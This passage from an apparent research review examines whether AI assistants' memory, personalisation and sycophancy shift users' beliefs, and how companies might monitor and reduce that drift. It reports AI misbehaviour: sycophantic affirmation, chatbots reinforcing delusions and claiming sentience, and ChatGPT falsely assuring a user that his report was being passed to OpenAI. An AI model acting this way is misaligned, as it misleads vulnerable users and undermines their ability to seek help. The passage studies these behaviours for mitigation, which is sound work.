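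The extra trend is the assistant's effect. If self-rated patience rises by 0.1 points a week in the comparison group and 0.5 in the assistant's group, the extra trend is 0.4 points a week, or 1.6 points after four weeks. The model can also use the early answers of people who later drop out. Its estimate is unbiased if those answers and the other recorded data explain who left, but not if people left because of a change that no survey recorded.

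*AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) used this kind of model in a trial of a well-being app for students, and included everyone regardless of how much they used the app. The trend in loneliness was 0.05 points per unit of time lower for students with the app than for the control group, and the trend in sense of belonging was 0.06 points higher. Both differences were statistically significant but very small. The usual model assumes a steady trend, so a belief that shifts in the first week and then stays the same can look like a slow drift.

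If researchers only observe people, they need a different method to judge what came first. A cross-lagged model predicts each measure from earlier values of both:

later loneliness = a × earlier loneliness + b × earlier chatbot use

later chatbot use = c × earlier chatbot use + d × earlier loneliness

Here b shows whether heavy users became lonelier than light users who started out equally lonely, and d (not the effect size) shows whether lonely people increased their use. But b can be positive even if chatbots have no effect. A shy man may be lonelier than average all year and also use a chatbot more, and one imperfect loneliness score at the start won't fully capture how lonely he usually is. More elaborate versions need at least three surveys to separate each person's usual level from their ups and downs. No version can rule out an unrecorded event, such as a breakup, that first increases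 chatbot use and later deepens loneliness.

### Five days of personalised advice

The Google DeepMind trial by Akbulut and colleagues is the most direct test of personalisation. Participants filled in a long survey about their lives and personalities, then discussed relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. The chatbot received summaries of earlier conversations for one group, a summary of survey answers for another, and neither for the third. The analysis covers 992 people who completed every session.

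Participants clearly noticed the personalisation, but it didn't make them feel closer to the chatbot. Closeness rose by 0.15 points a day in the group without personalisation, and at almost the same rate in the other two groups. Each group's average rating over the trial was between 4.16 and 4.22. Repeated use alone seems to have created a feeling of familiarity.

Self-efficacy, the trial's closest measure of self-concept, did not differ significantly between the groups either. The effect size was −0.09 for memory and 0.00 for the survey. Based on the standard errors, the true effects were probably between −0.25 and 0.05 and between −0.15 and 0.15, respectively. Akbulut and colleagues calculated these effect sizes relative to the variation left after adjusting for people's first scores, which makes them larger than an ordinary d. Five days of personalisation therefore did not change people's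 general confidence by much.

The clearest result on social beliefs was that, after five days, people whose chatbot had memory or no personalisation felt less comfortable asking acquaintances, friends and experts for advice than they had before, while the survey group's comfort with friends and experts held steady. Measured relative to comfort with chatbots, the survey group's comfort with experts was 0.30 points higher than that of the group without personalisation, and this difference remained significant after correction for testing many outcomes. The difference for friends was 0.25 points, just short of significance. Part of each difference comes from the survey group's slightly lower comfort with chatbots. The differences in comfort with people alone were about 0.23 points for experts and 0.18 for friends.

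Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot drawing on a large file of survey answers feels like a machine, while one that remembers yesterday's conversation feels more like a person and could more easily replace one. This doesn't explain why comfort also fell among people whose chatbot remembered nothing. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so the fall might have come from spending five days thinking about difficult relationships. The researchers departed from their planned analysis by combining all four kinds of adviser in one model. They had good statistical reasons, but the result needs replication.

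The researchers designed the trial to detect effects of at least 0.30 standard deviations, the smallest they considered interesting. They aimed for 380 people per group, which would have given at least 90% power, but ended up with about 330. Without adjusting for earlier scores, a sample of that size has a 73% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 and a 25% chance of detecting 0.1, and adjusting improves these odds. The results are good evidence against moderate effects within five days but weak evidence against small ones. A belief that shifted by 0.02 standard deviations a day would move 0.1 in five days, which the trial would probably miss, and 0.6 in a month.

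Akbulut and colleagues also told the chatbot to use only what participants had stated and not to speculate about them, so the trial didn't test what happens when an assistant acts on its own inferences.

The instructions on how to personalise affected users separately from the information the chatbot remembered. In the first session, the memory chatbot had no earlier sessions to draw on, yet its users were already less receptive to its advice than the group without personalisation (d = −0.35). A future trial could give every chatbot the same instructions and vary only the information, for example by giving the comparison group's chatbot notes about the day's topic rather than about the user.

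### Four weeks with and without memory

Kirk and colleagues' trial tested the effects of memory over a longer period. In the memory group, the model received summaries of each person's earlier conversations, covering facts, preferences and emotions, with instructions to use them. Users in this group rated how well the AI remembered them at 84 out of 100, compared with 33 in the group without memory. Memory had no significant effect on emotional health (well-being, anxiety and depression) or social health (loneliness and social connectedness), but it did affect beliefs about AI. The memory group saw their assistant as slightly more like a friend than a tool, by 3 points out of 100, and saw AI as 4.5 points more conscious.

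Warmth had no significant effect on health either. The difference in social health between people who used the warm version and people who used the cold one was 0.04 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.02 to 0.10, so the trial rules out all but very small effects on this measure. People who discussed emotional topics ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed politics (0.06 standard deviations).

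The three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues found that an affirming assistant reduced satisfaction with real-life interactions. This finding and those of Kirk and colleagues can both be true, because someone can have as many friends as before, and feel no lonelier, while finding time with them a little less rewarding. Kirk and colleagues' scores for social health would probably not reflect that change, and none of their main outcomes measured self-concept.

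Both memory trials suggest that giving an assistant access to past conversations affects users less than people often assume. However, neither trial gave the assistant more than four weeks of history, and neither followed up with the people who had used it every day. Someone who has used ChatGPT for years has a much longer record, built from conversations they chose to have.

### Asking people to stop

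As more people use assistants, researchers will find it harder to recruit anyone who doesn't. A deactivation study avoids this problem by randomly assigning existing users to stop. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. Half gave up AI assistants for 14 days and the rest for one day. A browser extension enforced this by blocking 36 web addresses.

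Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more among people who stopped for two weeks than in the one-day group (p = 0.028). The two-week group also reported more social support (0.10) and more frequent contact with people in person (0.18). Two weeks after the experiment ended, they were still less lonely, by 0.16 standard deviations (p = 0.016). The two loneliness estimates are too imprecise to show that the effect grew. Based on the p-values, the plausible range is 0.01 to 0.19 for the first and 0.03 to 0.30 for the second.

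These people mostly used ChatGPT for work and practical tasks, not for company. In written comments, about 8% of those who had stopped for two weeks mentioned turning to people, such as relatives or colleagues, for help or conversation they would otherwise have sought from AI. An assistant might therefore affect someone's social life just by answering questions they used to ask other people, even if it says nothing about their friends.

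The study also measured something close to self-concept. At the follow-up, people who had stopped using AI for two weeks felt more competent and more in control of their choices than the one-day group, by 0.18 standard deviations on each measure. Neither difference was significant when the two weeks ended, so both appeared only after people could use AI again. Managing without AI may have given them confidence that took time to show, or the differences may reflect who answered the last survey.

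Having established users stop using an assistant shows how it affects them now, including those who have built their routines around it. An experiment that starts people on a new chatbot can't show this in a few weeks. Zhao and colleagues found larger reductions in loneliness among people who had had ChatGPT accounts longer, which would fit effects that build up with use. But early adopters may differ from later ones in other ways.

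A deactivation study can miss a permanent change in belief. Suppose a year with an assistant permanently raised a woman's rating of her own patience from 60 to 66. If she stops using it for two weeks, she still answers 66, as do similar women who keep using it, so the study finds no effect. A study that had followed her from the start would have found the six-point rise. Researchers looking for drift therefore need both designs, because finding no difference after people stop could mean that the assistant never had an effect or that the effect is irreversible.

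Participants in such a study also know which group they are in. Someone who has gone two weeks without AI, partly for an $80 bonus, may expect to feel more sociable and answer accordingly. Giving the comparison group a one-day break made the groups' experiences more alike, but people still knew how long they had stopped. Two weeks after the experiment, the two-week group reported spending much less time on AI than the one-day group (a difference of 0.43 standard deviations), but the ChatGPT records that 326 people shared showed no significant difference. The records cover only one product and about half the participants, so they may have missed a real reduction. But people might also have overstated how much they had cut back, in which case their loneliness ratings could be biased too. Reports from friends or records of phone calls would be a useful check.

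In the two-week group, 14% of participants did not complete the final survey, compared with 26% of the one-day group, whose bonus was under $6. Zhao and colleagues got similar results when they gave more weight to participants who resembled those who dropped out, but this method can correct only for differences they had measured. They also excluded anyone who would not give up AI for $40 a week, so they probably missed the most dependent users.

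A better test of user modeling would let people keep their assistant but randomly switch off its memory, because taking away the whole assistant can't show which part of it matters. Volunteers could switch off memory in their settings, and companies could use holdout groups to run the test without recruiting volunteers.

### A year of observation

No experiment has yet assigned people to use an assistant for a year, so the longest studies only observe them. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to fictional characters and other invented personas. About 12 months later, 439 answered again, a dropout rate of 63%. The main outcome was a well-being questionnaire that included questions about loneliness, belonging and support from others.

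People who used chatbots heavily at the start tended to still do so a year later, and heavy users at the second survey reported lower well-being. They also spent less time with other people in person, which statistically accounted for less than a third of the link between heavy use and lower well-being. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the results are consistent with chatbots replacing human company.

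The order of events is unclear, even though the study lasted a year, because the second survey measured chatbot use, time with people and well-being all at once. If someone lost touch with friends in March, became unhappy in April and turned to Character.AI in May, that survey would show the same pattern as if the chatbot had come first. Only the association between use at the start and well-being a year later respects the order of events, and it was close to zero after adjusting for well-being at the start and later use (−0.03 for intensity of use, p = 0.51). Adjusting for later use could hide an effect that operates through continued use, but estimating that effect relies on later use and later well-being, which were measured at the same time.

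The dropout is another problem, though much of it occurred because around 60% of the original participants were no longer active on Prolific, the recruitment website, and the researchers could not contact them. Nearly everyone else replied. But people who had used Character.AI more intensively at the start were less likely to return, as were people with higher well-being. The heaviest users, who matter most for this question, are therefore under-represented.

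A study's average can change because of who drops out, even if no user changes. For example, if half of the users rate their lives 6 out of 7 and half rate them 4, and only 20% of the happier half and 60% of the less happy half return after a year, the average falls from 5 to 4.5. Following the same individuals avoids this error, but the results can still mislead if people left because of something that happened during the year. The study would have no later data on a user who became isolated and stopped answering surveys, or on one who got a new job and no longer had time for them.

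Zhang and colleagues used a Heckman correction, which estimates how likely each person was to return and adjusts the results accordingly. One of the best predictors was how many tasks a person had already completed on Prolific. The correction works well only if such predictors are related to returning but aren't separately connected to later well-being, which can't be confirmed from the data. Collecting contact details that don't depend on the recruitment website would have prevented much of the dropout. A survey every three months would have made it clearer whether the chatbot use or the isolation came first.

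## Watching for drift in a service people already use

A company that runs an assistant can study drift in ways that outside researchers can't, because it has millions of users, can switch features on or off at random, and keeps records of what people type. But those records don't directly show what people believe. Someone who writes "you're right, she never listens" may believe it or may just want to end the conversation. A monitoring programme would therefore combine several kinds of evidence.

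| Part | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Survey panel | Changes in what users believe about themselves and others | Whether the assistant caused them |
| Holdout group | The average effect of one feature, such as memory | Who the feature affected |
| Profile audit | Whether stored profiles and users' self-descriptions grow more alike | Why they do |
| Conversation classifier | What users and assistants write, across millions of conversations | What users believe afterwards |
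| Simulated users | How a new model behaves in long conversations | Any effect on people |

### Panels that link surveys to use

A survey panel is a group of users who agree to answer the same questions every few months and to let the company link their answers to their use of the assistant. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey that had some of these features. In November 2024 OpenAI showed some users of ChatGPT's voice mode a pop-up with 11 multiple-choice questions, and 4,076 people answered. Of these, 1,743 were "power users", meaning they had been among the 1,000 heaviest users of voice mode on at least one day.

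The researchers linked people's answers to their accounts and compared the answers with automated labels on their conversations. Users who considered ChatGPT a friend also expressed affection in a larger share of their conversations, which suggests the labels measure something real. This comparison covered only about 400 people, because the researchers left out anyone who didn't mostly use English.

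Each respondent answered only once, and most of the questions were about ChatGPT. One was about whether using it had changed people's desire to interact with others, but to answer it, people have to judge both how they have changed and why. The respondents were also volunteers, and the survey pop-up appeared only on the website, although voice mode was at first available only on phones.

To detect drift, researchers would invite a random sample of new users to join a panel in their first week, before the assistant has learned much about them, and would keep surveying those who stop using the assistant. If panel members rated their friends as less patient after a year, that alone wouldn't show that the assistant was the cause, because a panel has no control group.

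### Keeping some users off memory

A holdout group provides the missing comparison. The company gives memory to most new users, withholds it from a few chosen at random, and surveys both groups.

The main advantage of monitoring a widely used service is its number of users. By the formula for statistical power, detecting an effect of 0.05 standard deviations takes about 6,300 people per group, and detecting an effect of 0.02 takes about 39,000. No academic trial of assistants has come close to the larger figure, but a service with hundreds of millions of users could reach it even if only one person in twenty answered the survey. The company would still need to check that similar people answered in both groups.

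Comparing users who have memory with a holdout group who don't measures only the effect of memory, because the assistant still infers things about the holdout group from the current conversation. If assistants change beliefs mainly by agreeing with people, both groups' beliefs could drift equally and the comparison would show no difference. The company could add another group, such as one whose assistant has memory but doesn't use it when giving advice about other people. It should also start with new users, because taking memory away from established users mainly measures how they react to losing it.

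Phang and colleagues argue that users should know about any experiment on their emotional well-being and should opt in. A company can still use random assignment if it asks for consent first and randomises only the people who agree, although the results may not apply to those who refuse. No company appears to have published a holdout test of how an assistant's memory affects users' beliefs.

### Comparing stored profiles with self-descriptions

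In a profile audit, the company saves dated copies of consenting users' profiles and asks those users to rate themselves on the same traits. It has to save the copies deliberately, because systems such as ChatGPT's memory rewrite their summaries over time.

Suppose an assistant's profile of a woman contains nothing about confidence in January, when she rates her confidence at 60 out of 100. By April the profile includes "lacks confidence at work", but her rating is still 60. By July her rating has fallen to 48. The profile changed first, as one would expect if the assistant had influenced her. If her rating had dropped before the note appeared, the note would more likely reflect a change that was already under way.

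Even across thousands of users, the order of events would be weak evidence of cause. The woman may have mentioned her doubts to the assistant before they were strong enough to affect her questionnaire answers, and her later answers may echo the assistant's wording. A stronger audit would include Kim's comparison between inferences the system hides and ones it uses in its replies, with inferences assigned to the two groups at random.

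An audit can also check the profile for signs of a feedback loop. If a note changes from "sometimes avoids conflict" to "avoids conflict", auditors can look for new messages that justify the stronger wording. This requires no survey, but it can't show whether the user has come to believe the stronger description.

### What classifiers have found in ordinary conversations

A conversation classifier is a language model that reads a conversation and answers a fixed question about it, such as whether the user expresses loneliness. Phang and colleagues used 25 of them to produce about 36 million labels for more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations. Five broad classifiers checked for signs of loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, low or high self-esteem, and dependence. If one of these detected such signs, narrower classifiers checked for specific behaviour, such as the assistant calling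 the user by a pet name.

The researchers then followed about 6,000 power users for up to three months. Most users rarely or never triggered most of the classifiers, while a few triggered them in over half of their conversations. For people who had used voice mode on at least 14 days, the researchers fitted a trend line to the daily share of conversations that triggered each classifier. Most of the lines were flat or falling, but a minority rose.

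Tracking individuals this way comes closer to measuring drift than counting conversations does, but the trend lines only track the language in those conversations. Someone whose line for loneliness rises may be lonelier, or just more willing to talk about it. Some of the trends may also be statistical artefacts. People entered the study on a day of unusually heavy use, so regression to the mean could make a line fall. A line through 14 noisy days will also sometimes rise by chance. Phang and colleagues also say they couldn't separate the model's influence from events in users' lives.

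*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked more directly at what assistants tell people about themselves and others. The study covered 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. A small model discarded clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest. One rating was for "reality distortion potential", the risk that a conversation leads the user to form false beliefs. Opus rated this risk severe in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300.

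Moderate or severe potential for distortion most often concerned other people's mental states, as when Claude declared that someone "is clearly a narcissist". Users' own identity and abilities were also common subjects. In these conversations, Claude mostly endorsed what the user already believed or sounded certain about things it could not know. It seldom invented facts. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle were rated moderate or severe, the highest rate of any topic, compared with less than 1% for software development.

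A high rating means Claude said something that could mislead, whether or not the user accepted it. Sharma and colleagues also searched for signs that users had adopted a distorted belief, such as acting on it, and found them in 0.048% of conversations. They consider this a lower bound, since people often don't return to describe what happened next.

Classification errors could instead make the estimates too high. If Opus wrongly rated 1 in 2,000 harmless conversations as severe, those errors would account for 0.05 of the 0.076 percentage points. In the researchers' checks, over 95% of ratings fell within one level of a human's rating, but this can't rule out such errors because it counts "moderate" and "severe" as a match.

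For privacy reasons, the researchers analysed each conversation in isolation, so they could not have seen a belief build up over several weeks. They did look for trends across the whole service, using over 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations rated moderate or severe became more common, particularly from about June 2025. This might be due to new models, users becoming more willing to confide in Claude, or a change in who leaves feedback. Users gave flagged conversations a thumbs-up more often than others, so a company that tracked only satisfaction would miss the problem.

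Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) measured sycophancy in conversations where people ask what they should do in their own lives. Researchers found about 38,000 of these among 639,000 conversations from March and April 2026, each with a different user. A classifier detected sycophancy in 9% of the guidance conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Relationships made up 12% of the guidance conversations, so they accounted for about a third of the sycophantic ones. In one common form, Claude agreed that the other person was in the wrong after hearing only the user's side.

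Anthropic acknowledges that transcripts can't show whether Claude changed anyone's mind or whom people would otherwise have asked. Google does not appear to have published a comparable study of Gemini conversations.

### What simulated users can test

Developers can find a model's faults in logs only after people have been exposed to them. To find faults earlier, developers have a second language model play a user in long conversations with the assistant before release. They can repeat the same difficult situation with every new version without harming anyone.

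Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, had the model Kimi K2 play users with conspiracy theories, signs of mania or grand scientific ideas. They ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each with GPT-4o and GPT-5. Half ran on ChatGPT's website, where research assistants copied the messages across by hand, and half ran through the API, which programmers use. On the website, GPT-5 showed about a third as much harmful behaviour as GPT-4o, counting sycophancy, escalation, harmful advice and the reinforcement of delusions.

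The test conditions strongly affected the results. GPT-4o behaved almost twice as badly through the API as on the website, although OpenAI offers that API version for evaluating the model behind the website. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated an API test two months later, the result reversed. The two human graders also agreed only moderately (a correlation of 0.41 for individual behaviours). The researchers used temporary chats to keep one conversation from affecting the next, so even their website tests don't measure the effect of memory.

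OpenAI publishes scores from similar tests, in which simulated users try to draw a model into unsafe replies over a long conversation. *GPT-5.6* (2026), its report on an August 2026 update, gives the share of the assistant's messages that complied with company policy. For emotional reliance, meaning unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT, the share was 98.9% for the previous model and 96.1% for its replacement, GPT-5.6 Sol. For self-harm, it fell from 96.7% to 90.1%, the only drop OpenAI describes as statistically significant. OpenAI saw no such deterioration in online experiments, released the model and said it would investigate the discrepancy. The simulated users may have exposed failures too rare to detect in ordinary use, or they may behave unlike real users.

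A month later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported improvements over GPT-5.6 Sol on tests covering mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. OpenAI warns that error rates on these tests, which are deliberately hard, don't represent ordinary conversations.

Anthropic uses a method that falls between simulation and log analysis. It takes conversations that users shared through the feedback button, in which older models were sycophantic, and has a new model continue them as if it had written the earlier replies. The users' messages are real, but they can't respond to what the new model writes.

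None of these tests can show that human beliefs change. Suppose Kimi K2, playing a worried employee, writes by the fifteenth turn that it is now certain its colleagues are plotting against it. It has written what such a character might plausibly say, but it holds no belief that will affect what it does tomorrow. With different instructions, it might have dismissed the same replies from the assistant. The test does show that the assistant encouraged the suspicion, but researchers need a trial with human participants to find out how often people would come to share it. They could then check whether simulated users respond to an assistant as the participants did, though they would have to repeat the check for each new model and each new kind of conversation.

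### Nineteen people who reported harm

Company studies of logs rarely follow one person's conversations in detail. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) follows 19 people who reported, or whose families reported, that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. Their logs contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o.

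Some of these people responded to a survey that the researchers advertised through social media, public announcements and word of mouth. Others came through the Human Line Project, a support group for people harmed by AI, and journalists referred some whose stories they had investigated. The researchers excluded logs that were not in English, were hard to parse or showed no evidence of delusions.

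Because of this selection, the study can't show how common delusional spirals are. It also can't show that sycophancy causes them, since it has no comparison group of heavy users who came to no harm. The researchers classed more than 70% of the chatbots' messages as sycophantic, but one of the most common types was summarising what the user had just said, which good listeners also do. A more specific type, attributing grand significance to the user or the conversation, appeared in 37.5% of the chatbots' messages.

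In the logs, after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it within its next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to imply that it was sentient. Conversations went on more than twice as long after romantic messages as after others. Such messages may have kept people talking, or people who were already absorbed may have been more likely to write them.

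Moore and colleagues used Gemini 3 Flash to label the messages with 28 categories. Two researchers read every message that Gemini had flagged as expressing suicidal or violent thoughts, and confirmed 69 of the 81 flags for suicidal thoughts but only 82 of the 133 for violent thoughts. So 38% of the violence flags were false, even among people selected because something had gone badly wrong. If violent messages were ten times rarer and Gemini raised as many false flags, only about 8 in 59 violence flags would be correct.

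### Why most flags would be wrong

Rarity causes the same problem for any detector on a large service. Suppose an assistant has a million users, and 1 in 1,000 of them has a seriously distorted belief about themselves or the people around them. That rate is the same order of magnitude as OpenAI's rough October 2025 estimate, reported by The Decoder, that 0.15% of weekly users showed signs of emotional dependence on ChatGPT.

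Suppose 1,000 of a service's 1 million users are affected. A detector with 80% sensitivity flags 800 of them and misses 200. If it also has 99% specificity, it wrongly flags 1% of the other 999,000 users, or 9,990 people. Only 800 of the 10,790 flags, about 7%, are correct.

A company can reduce false alarms by making the detector stricter or by checking each flag with a second detector.

| Method | Affected users flagged | Others flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
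|---|---|---|---|
| Original detector | 800 | 9,990 | 7% |
| Stricter detector (60% sensitivity, 99.9% specificity) | 600 | 999 | 38% |
| Two detectors like the original, with independent errors | 640 | 100 | 86% |

The last row is optimistic, because two language models reading the same conversation will often make the same mistake, such as taking fiction or sarcasm literally. A better second check would use different information, such as a short survey.

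A detector that is too unreliable for judging individuals can still be useful for comparing groups, because false flags occur in both. If memory doubled the number of affected users from 500 to 1,000 per million, the original detector would flag about 10,395 people in a million without memory and 10,790 in a million with it. That difference of 395 is about 2.7 times what chance alone would typically produce. But memory might also change how people write. If that raised the false-flag rate from 1% to 1.04%, the difference would be just as large even if nobody's beliefs were affected.

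### Why a small average shift can matter

Suppose a questionnaire measures how strongly people believe that others can't be trusted, and scores follow a bell curve. About 2.3% of people score more than two standard deviations above the average. If an assistant raises everyone's score by 0.2 standard deviations, the share above that original cutoff rises to about 3.6%.

Among a million users, about 13,000 more would then hold the belief very strongly. The share beyond three standard deviations would nearly double, from 0.13% to 0.26%. A detector could not identify the people who came to hold the belief very strongly because of the assistant, since each of them moved only slightly and many others already held it that strongly. A survey of a few hundred people per group could reveal the average shift.

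The calculation assumes that everyone shifts equally. But people who are already distrustful might shift more, which would enlarge the extreme group further, or they might not shift at all. The company should compare the share of extreme scores in the main and holdout groups directly. This takes larger samples than comparing averages. To detect a rise from 2.3% to 3.6% with 80% power, the company would need about 2,600 people in each group.

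### Setting alarm thresholds in advance

Before a company sees any results, it should write down which belief it will measure, how large a shift would matter and what it will do if a shift that large occurs. Otherwise, it will be tempted to explain away a change that would be expensive to fix. For example, it might commit to stop enabling memory for new users if satisfaction with friends is at least 0.1 standard deviations lower in the main group than in the holdout group and the difference is statistically significant.

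The threshold for acting should depend on how disruptive the response would be. Weak evidence can justify sending an extra survey, but withdrawing a feature that millions of people find useful requires much stronger evidence.

Repeated checks also increase the risk of a false alarm. Suppose a company surveys a fresh sample every month and uses the usual 5% significance threshold. Even if nothing has changed, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. If the company tracks ten beliefs, it should expect about six false alarms a year. A simple remedy for a single belief is to divide 5% by the number of checks, which gives a threshold of about 0.4% each month.

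If the company instead keeps adding new answers to the same dataset, it can use a method that Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming published for medical trials in 1979. The method requires very strong evidence at the early checks and less at later ones. With four equally spaced checks, the p-value thresholds are roughly 0.005%, 0.4%, 1.9% and 4.3%, and the overall chance of a false alarm stays at 5%.

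A small but persistent difference might never cross a strict monthly threshold. The cumulative sum method, which the statistician E. S. Page developed in 1954 for quality control in factories, adds up the evidence over time:

new total = previous total + this month's difference − 0.5

The difference is between the main and holdout groups, measured in standard errors (the typical size of a chance difference). If the total falls below zero, it restarts from zero, and an alarm sounds when it passes 4. If the true difference were one standard error, no single month would look remarkable, but the total would grow by about half a point a month and typically set off the alarm after about eight months. With no true difference, a false alarm would occur about once every 28 years on average. These figures apply only if each month's sample is new, because repeated answers from the same people share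 the same errors.

### Responding to an alarm

The first response to an alarm should be to check the measurements, because the company may have updated the classifier, reworded a question or attracted a different group of users. Kirgis and colleagues' reversed result is a reason to record which version of the model each person used. If the shift also appears in the holdout group, memory is unlikely to be the cause. If it appears only in the main group, the company can pause the feature's expansion while researchers interview consenting users and read some of their conversations.

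Most flags on individual users will be wrong, so they call for a gentler response. Having the assistant mention the other side of a quarrel would do almost no harm to thousands of wrongly flagged people, but locking their accounts or alerting their relatives could do more harm than the drift itself.

A flag is also useless if nobody acts on it. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Adler (2025), a former OpenAI researcher, analysed over a million words of conversation between ChatGPT and Allan Brooks. Over nearly a month, ChatGPT convinced Brooks that the world's fate was in his hands. According to Adler, OpenAI's safety tools repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages to Brooks. When Brooks tried to report what had happened, ChatGPT falsely assured him that it was passing the conversation to OpenAI for review. A company should give users a real way to report a problem and test whether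 its assistant describes that process truthfully.

Human review is slow. At ten minutes each, the 10,790 flags in the earlier example would take one person about 45 working weeks, and ChatGPT has hundreds of times as many users as the service in that example. *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help*, an investigation published by the Pulitzer Center, describes a tiny group of reviewers who could not keep up with the disturbing messages. A company should set its thresholds based on how many cases its reviewers can handle, and publish how many flagged cases it leaves unread.

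### The privacy cost

A company has to record a user's view of themselves repeatedly to find out whether an assistant is changing it. These records would be more intimate than the user profile that caused the concern, and the company could use them to personalise replies or sell advertising. Monitoring might also harm some of the people it is meant to protect. Three of Moore and colleagues' 19 participants felt that someone was watching them, and being told that a company tracks their beliefs could strengthen that feeling.

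Existing studies protect privacy partly by limiting what researchers can learn. Phang and colleagues had software label their power users' conversations without any person reading them, and kept only the labels. But to follow people over time, they had to attach the labels to accounts, which created a record of who had seemed lonely or dependent. Sharma and colleagues avoided creating such a record by treating each conversation separately, so they could not observe drift.

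Outside researchers can study conversations without receiving them if the company runs the analysis. In a 2026 pilot called Anthropic Insights, Anthropic did this for teams at Stanford, Oxford and the AI evaluation organisation METR, on about 250,000 conversations each. Its legal and privacy staff reviewed the plans first. This limits how far personal data spreads, but outsiders still depend on the company to approve their questions and run the analysis.

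A company can compare groups without knowing any individual's true answer by using randomised response, a technique Stanley Warner introduced in 1965. Suppose users are asked to answer yes or no to "My friends don't really understand me", but each user's device first tosses a virtual coin. On heads the user answers truthfully, and on tails the device sends a random yes or no. If 40% of the replies are yes, the random ones account for 25 percentage points, and the other 15 come from the half who answered truthfully, so the true share is about 30%. This method needs a sample between four and five times as large, which a big service can collect.

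Randomised response works for a holdout test because the test only compares averages. Randomised response can't identify a particular user who is in trouble, and any system that can has to keep information about that person. Companies should therefore keep the two purposes separate. They could measure average drift without individual profiles and offer individual monitoring only to people who ask for it, though the people most at risk may be the least likely to ask. They could store the individual monitoring records separately from the assistant's memory and delete them after a fixed period.

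## Choosing safeguards and checking that they work

The table pairs each route by which an assistant could change a belief with safeguards that might block it.

| Route | Possible safeguard | What researchers have tested |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant describes the user | Fewer psychological inferences, profiles that users can correct | Whether people accept the inferences |
| The user becomes more like the assistant | A plainer personality or a choice of styles | Nothing directly |
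| The assistant affirms the user | Training or instructions against sycophancy | Mostly the model's replies, sometimes users' beliefs |
| The assistant leaves facts out | Replies that include the other side | Unbiased evidence in a number puzzle |
| The user's own words change their view | Questions that prompt a second look | Nothing directly |
| Friends compare badly with the assistant | Breaks, a less attentive manner | Two weeks without AI |

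### Training and instructions against sycophancy

*Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) describes an early attempt to train sycophancy out of a model. After extra training on artificial examples, Google's PaLM models repeated users' opinions less often and stopped agreeing with clearly wrong sums. Telling someone they handled a quarrel well is a different fault, which Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) call social sycophancy in *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*. They note that existing remedies have had little effect on it.

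Training a model to be friendly can make it more sycophantic. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five models to reply more warmly and then asked them questions with checkable answers. The warm models' error rate was 7.4 percentage points higher than the originals'. The gap was 11 points when the user stated a false belief, such as London being the capital of France, and 12.1 points when the user also expressed an emotion.

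Retraining in general doesn't explain this, because models trained to be cold made about as many errors as the originals or fewer. Most of the warm models still did well on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a company that relied on those tests would have missed the problem. Any company that makes its assistant friendlier should measure sycophancy again.

A written instruction can also change a model's behavior. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) told GPT-5.4-mini to judge claims on their merits and to keep its position unless the user offered new evidence or a valid reason. On one test, the share of replies that agreed with the user's stated view fell from 71.7% to 54.8%. On another, in which a user repeatedly disputed the model's answers, accuracy rose from 59.6% to 81.9%.

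Naveed and Fain also had 200 people discuss policy topics, such as a four-day working week, with one of four versions of the model. People rated the version with this instruction as less respectful and less satisfying than the others. Its users changed their opinions about as often as users of the ordinary version, but were more likely to lose confidence in their opinions. With only about 50 people per version, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference in opinion change. It also can't show whether the loss of confidence was a good thing, because the topics have no right answer.

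### Turning statements into questions

Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Don't Tell*, tested a way to reduce sycophancy by changing the user's message instead of the model. They wrote 40 debatable questions, such as whether couples who share a mother tongue have stronger bonds, and reworded each as a statement, a belief ("I believe that…") and a conviction. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered every version, and two models graded the replies for sycophancy. Replies to questions showed almost no sycophancy, replies to statements showed more, and replies to beliefs and convictions showed the most.

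The researchers then compared three ways of reducing sycophancy in replies to statements. The figures below follow from the estimates in their statistical model.

| Method | Odds of a higher sycophancy score, divided by |
|---|---|
| Tell the model not to be sycophantic | 1.9 |
| Have the model turn the statement into a question, then answer it | 2.6 |
| Have a separate model write the question and pass on only that | 5.4 |

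The grading may exaggerate the benefit. Two of the graders' five criteria were excessive agreement and alignment with the user's preferences, and a neutral question contains no view to agree with. A reply to such a question could therefore score lower than a reply to a statement even if both gave the same answer.

Rewriting a user's statement as a question removes a cue about what the user wants to hear, so it should mainly keep the model from affirming the user's view. It can't supply missing facts. When "My sister is being selfish" becomes "Is my sister being selfish?", the model still has only one side of the story. The method also doesn't change messages that are already questions, including loaded ones such as "why am I so bad at keeping friends?"

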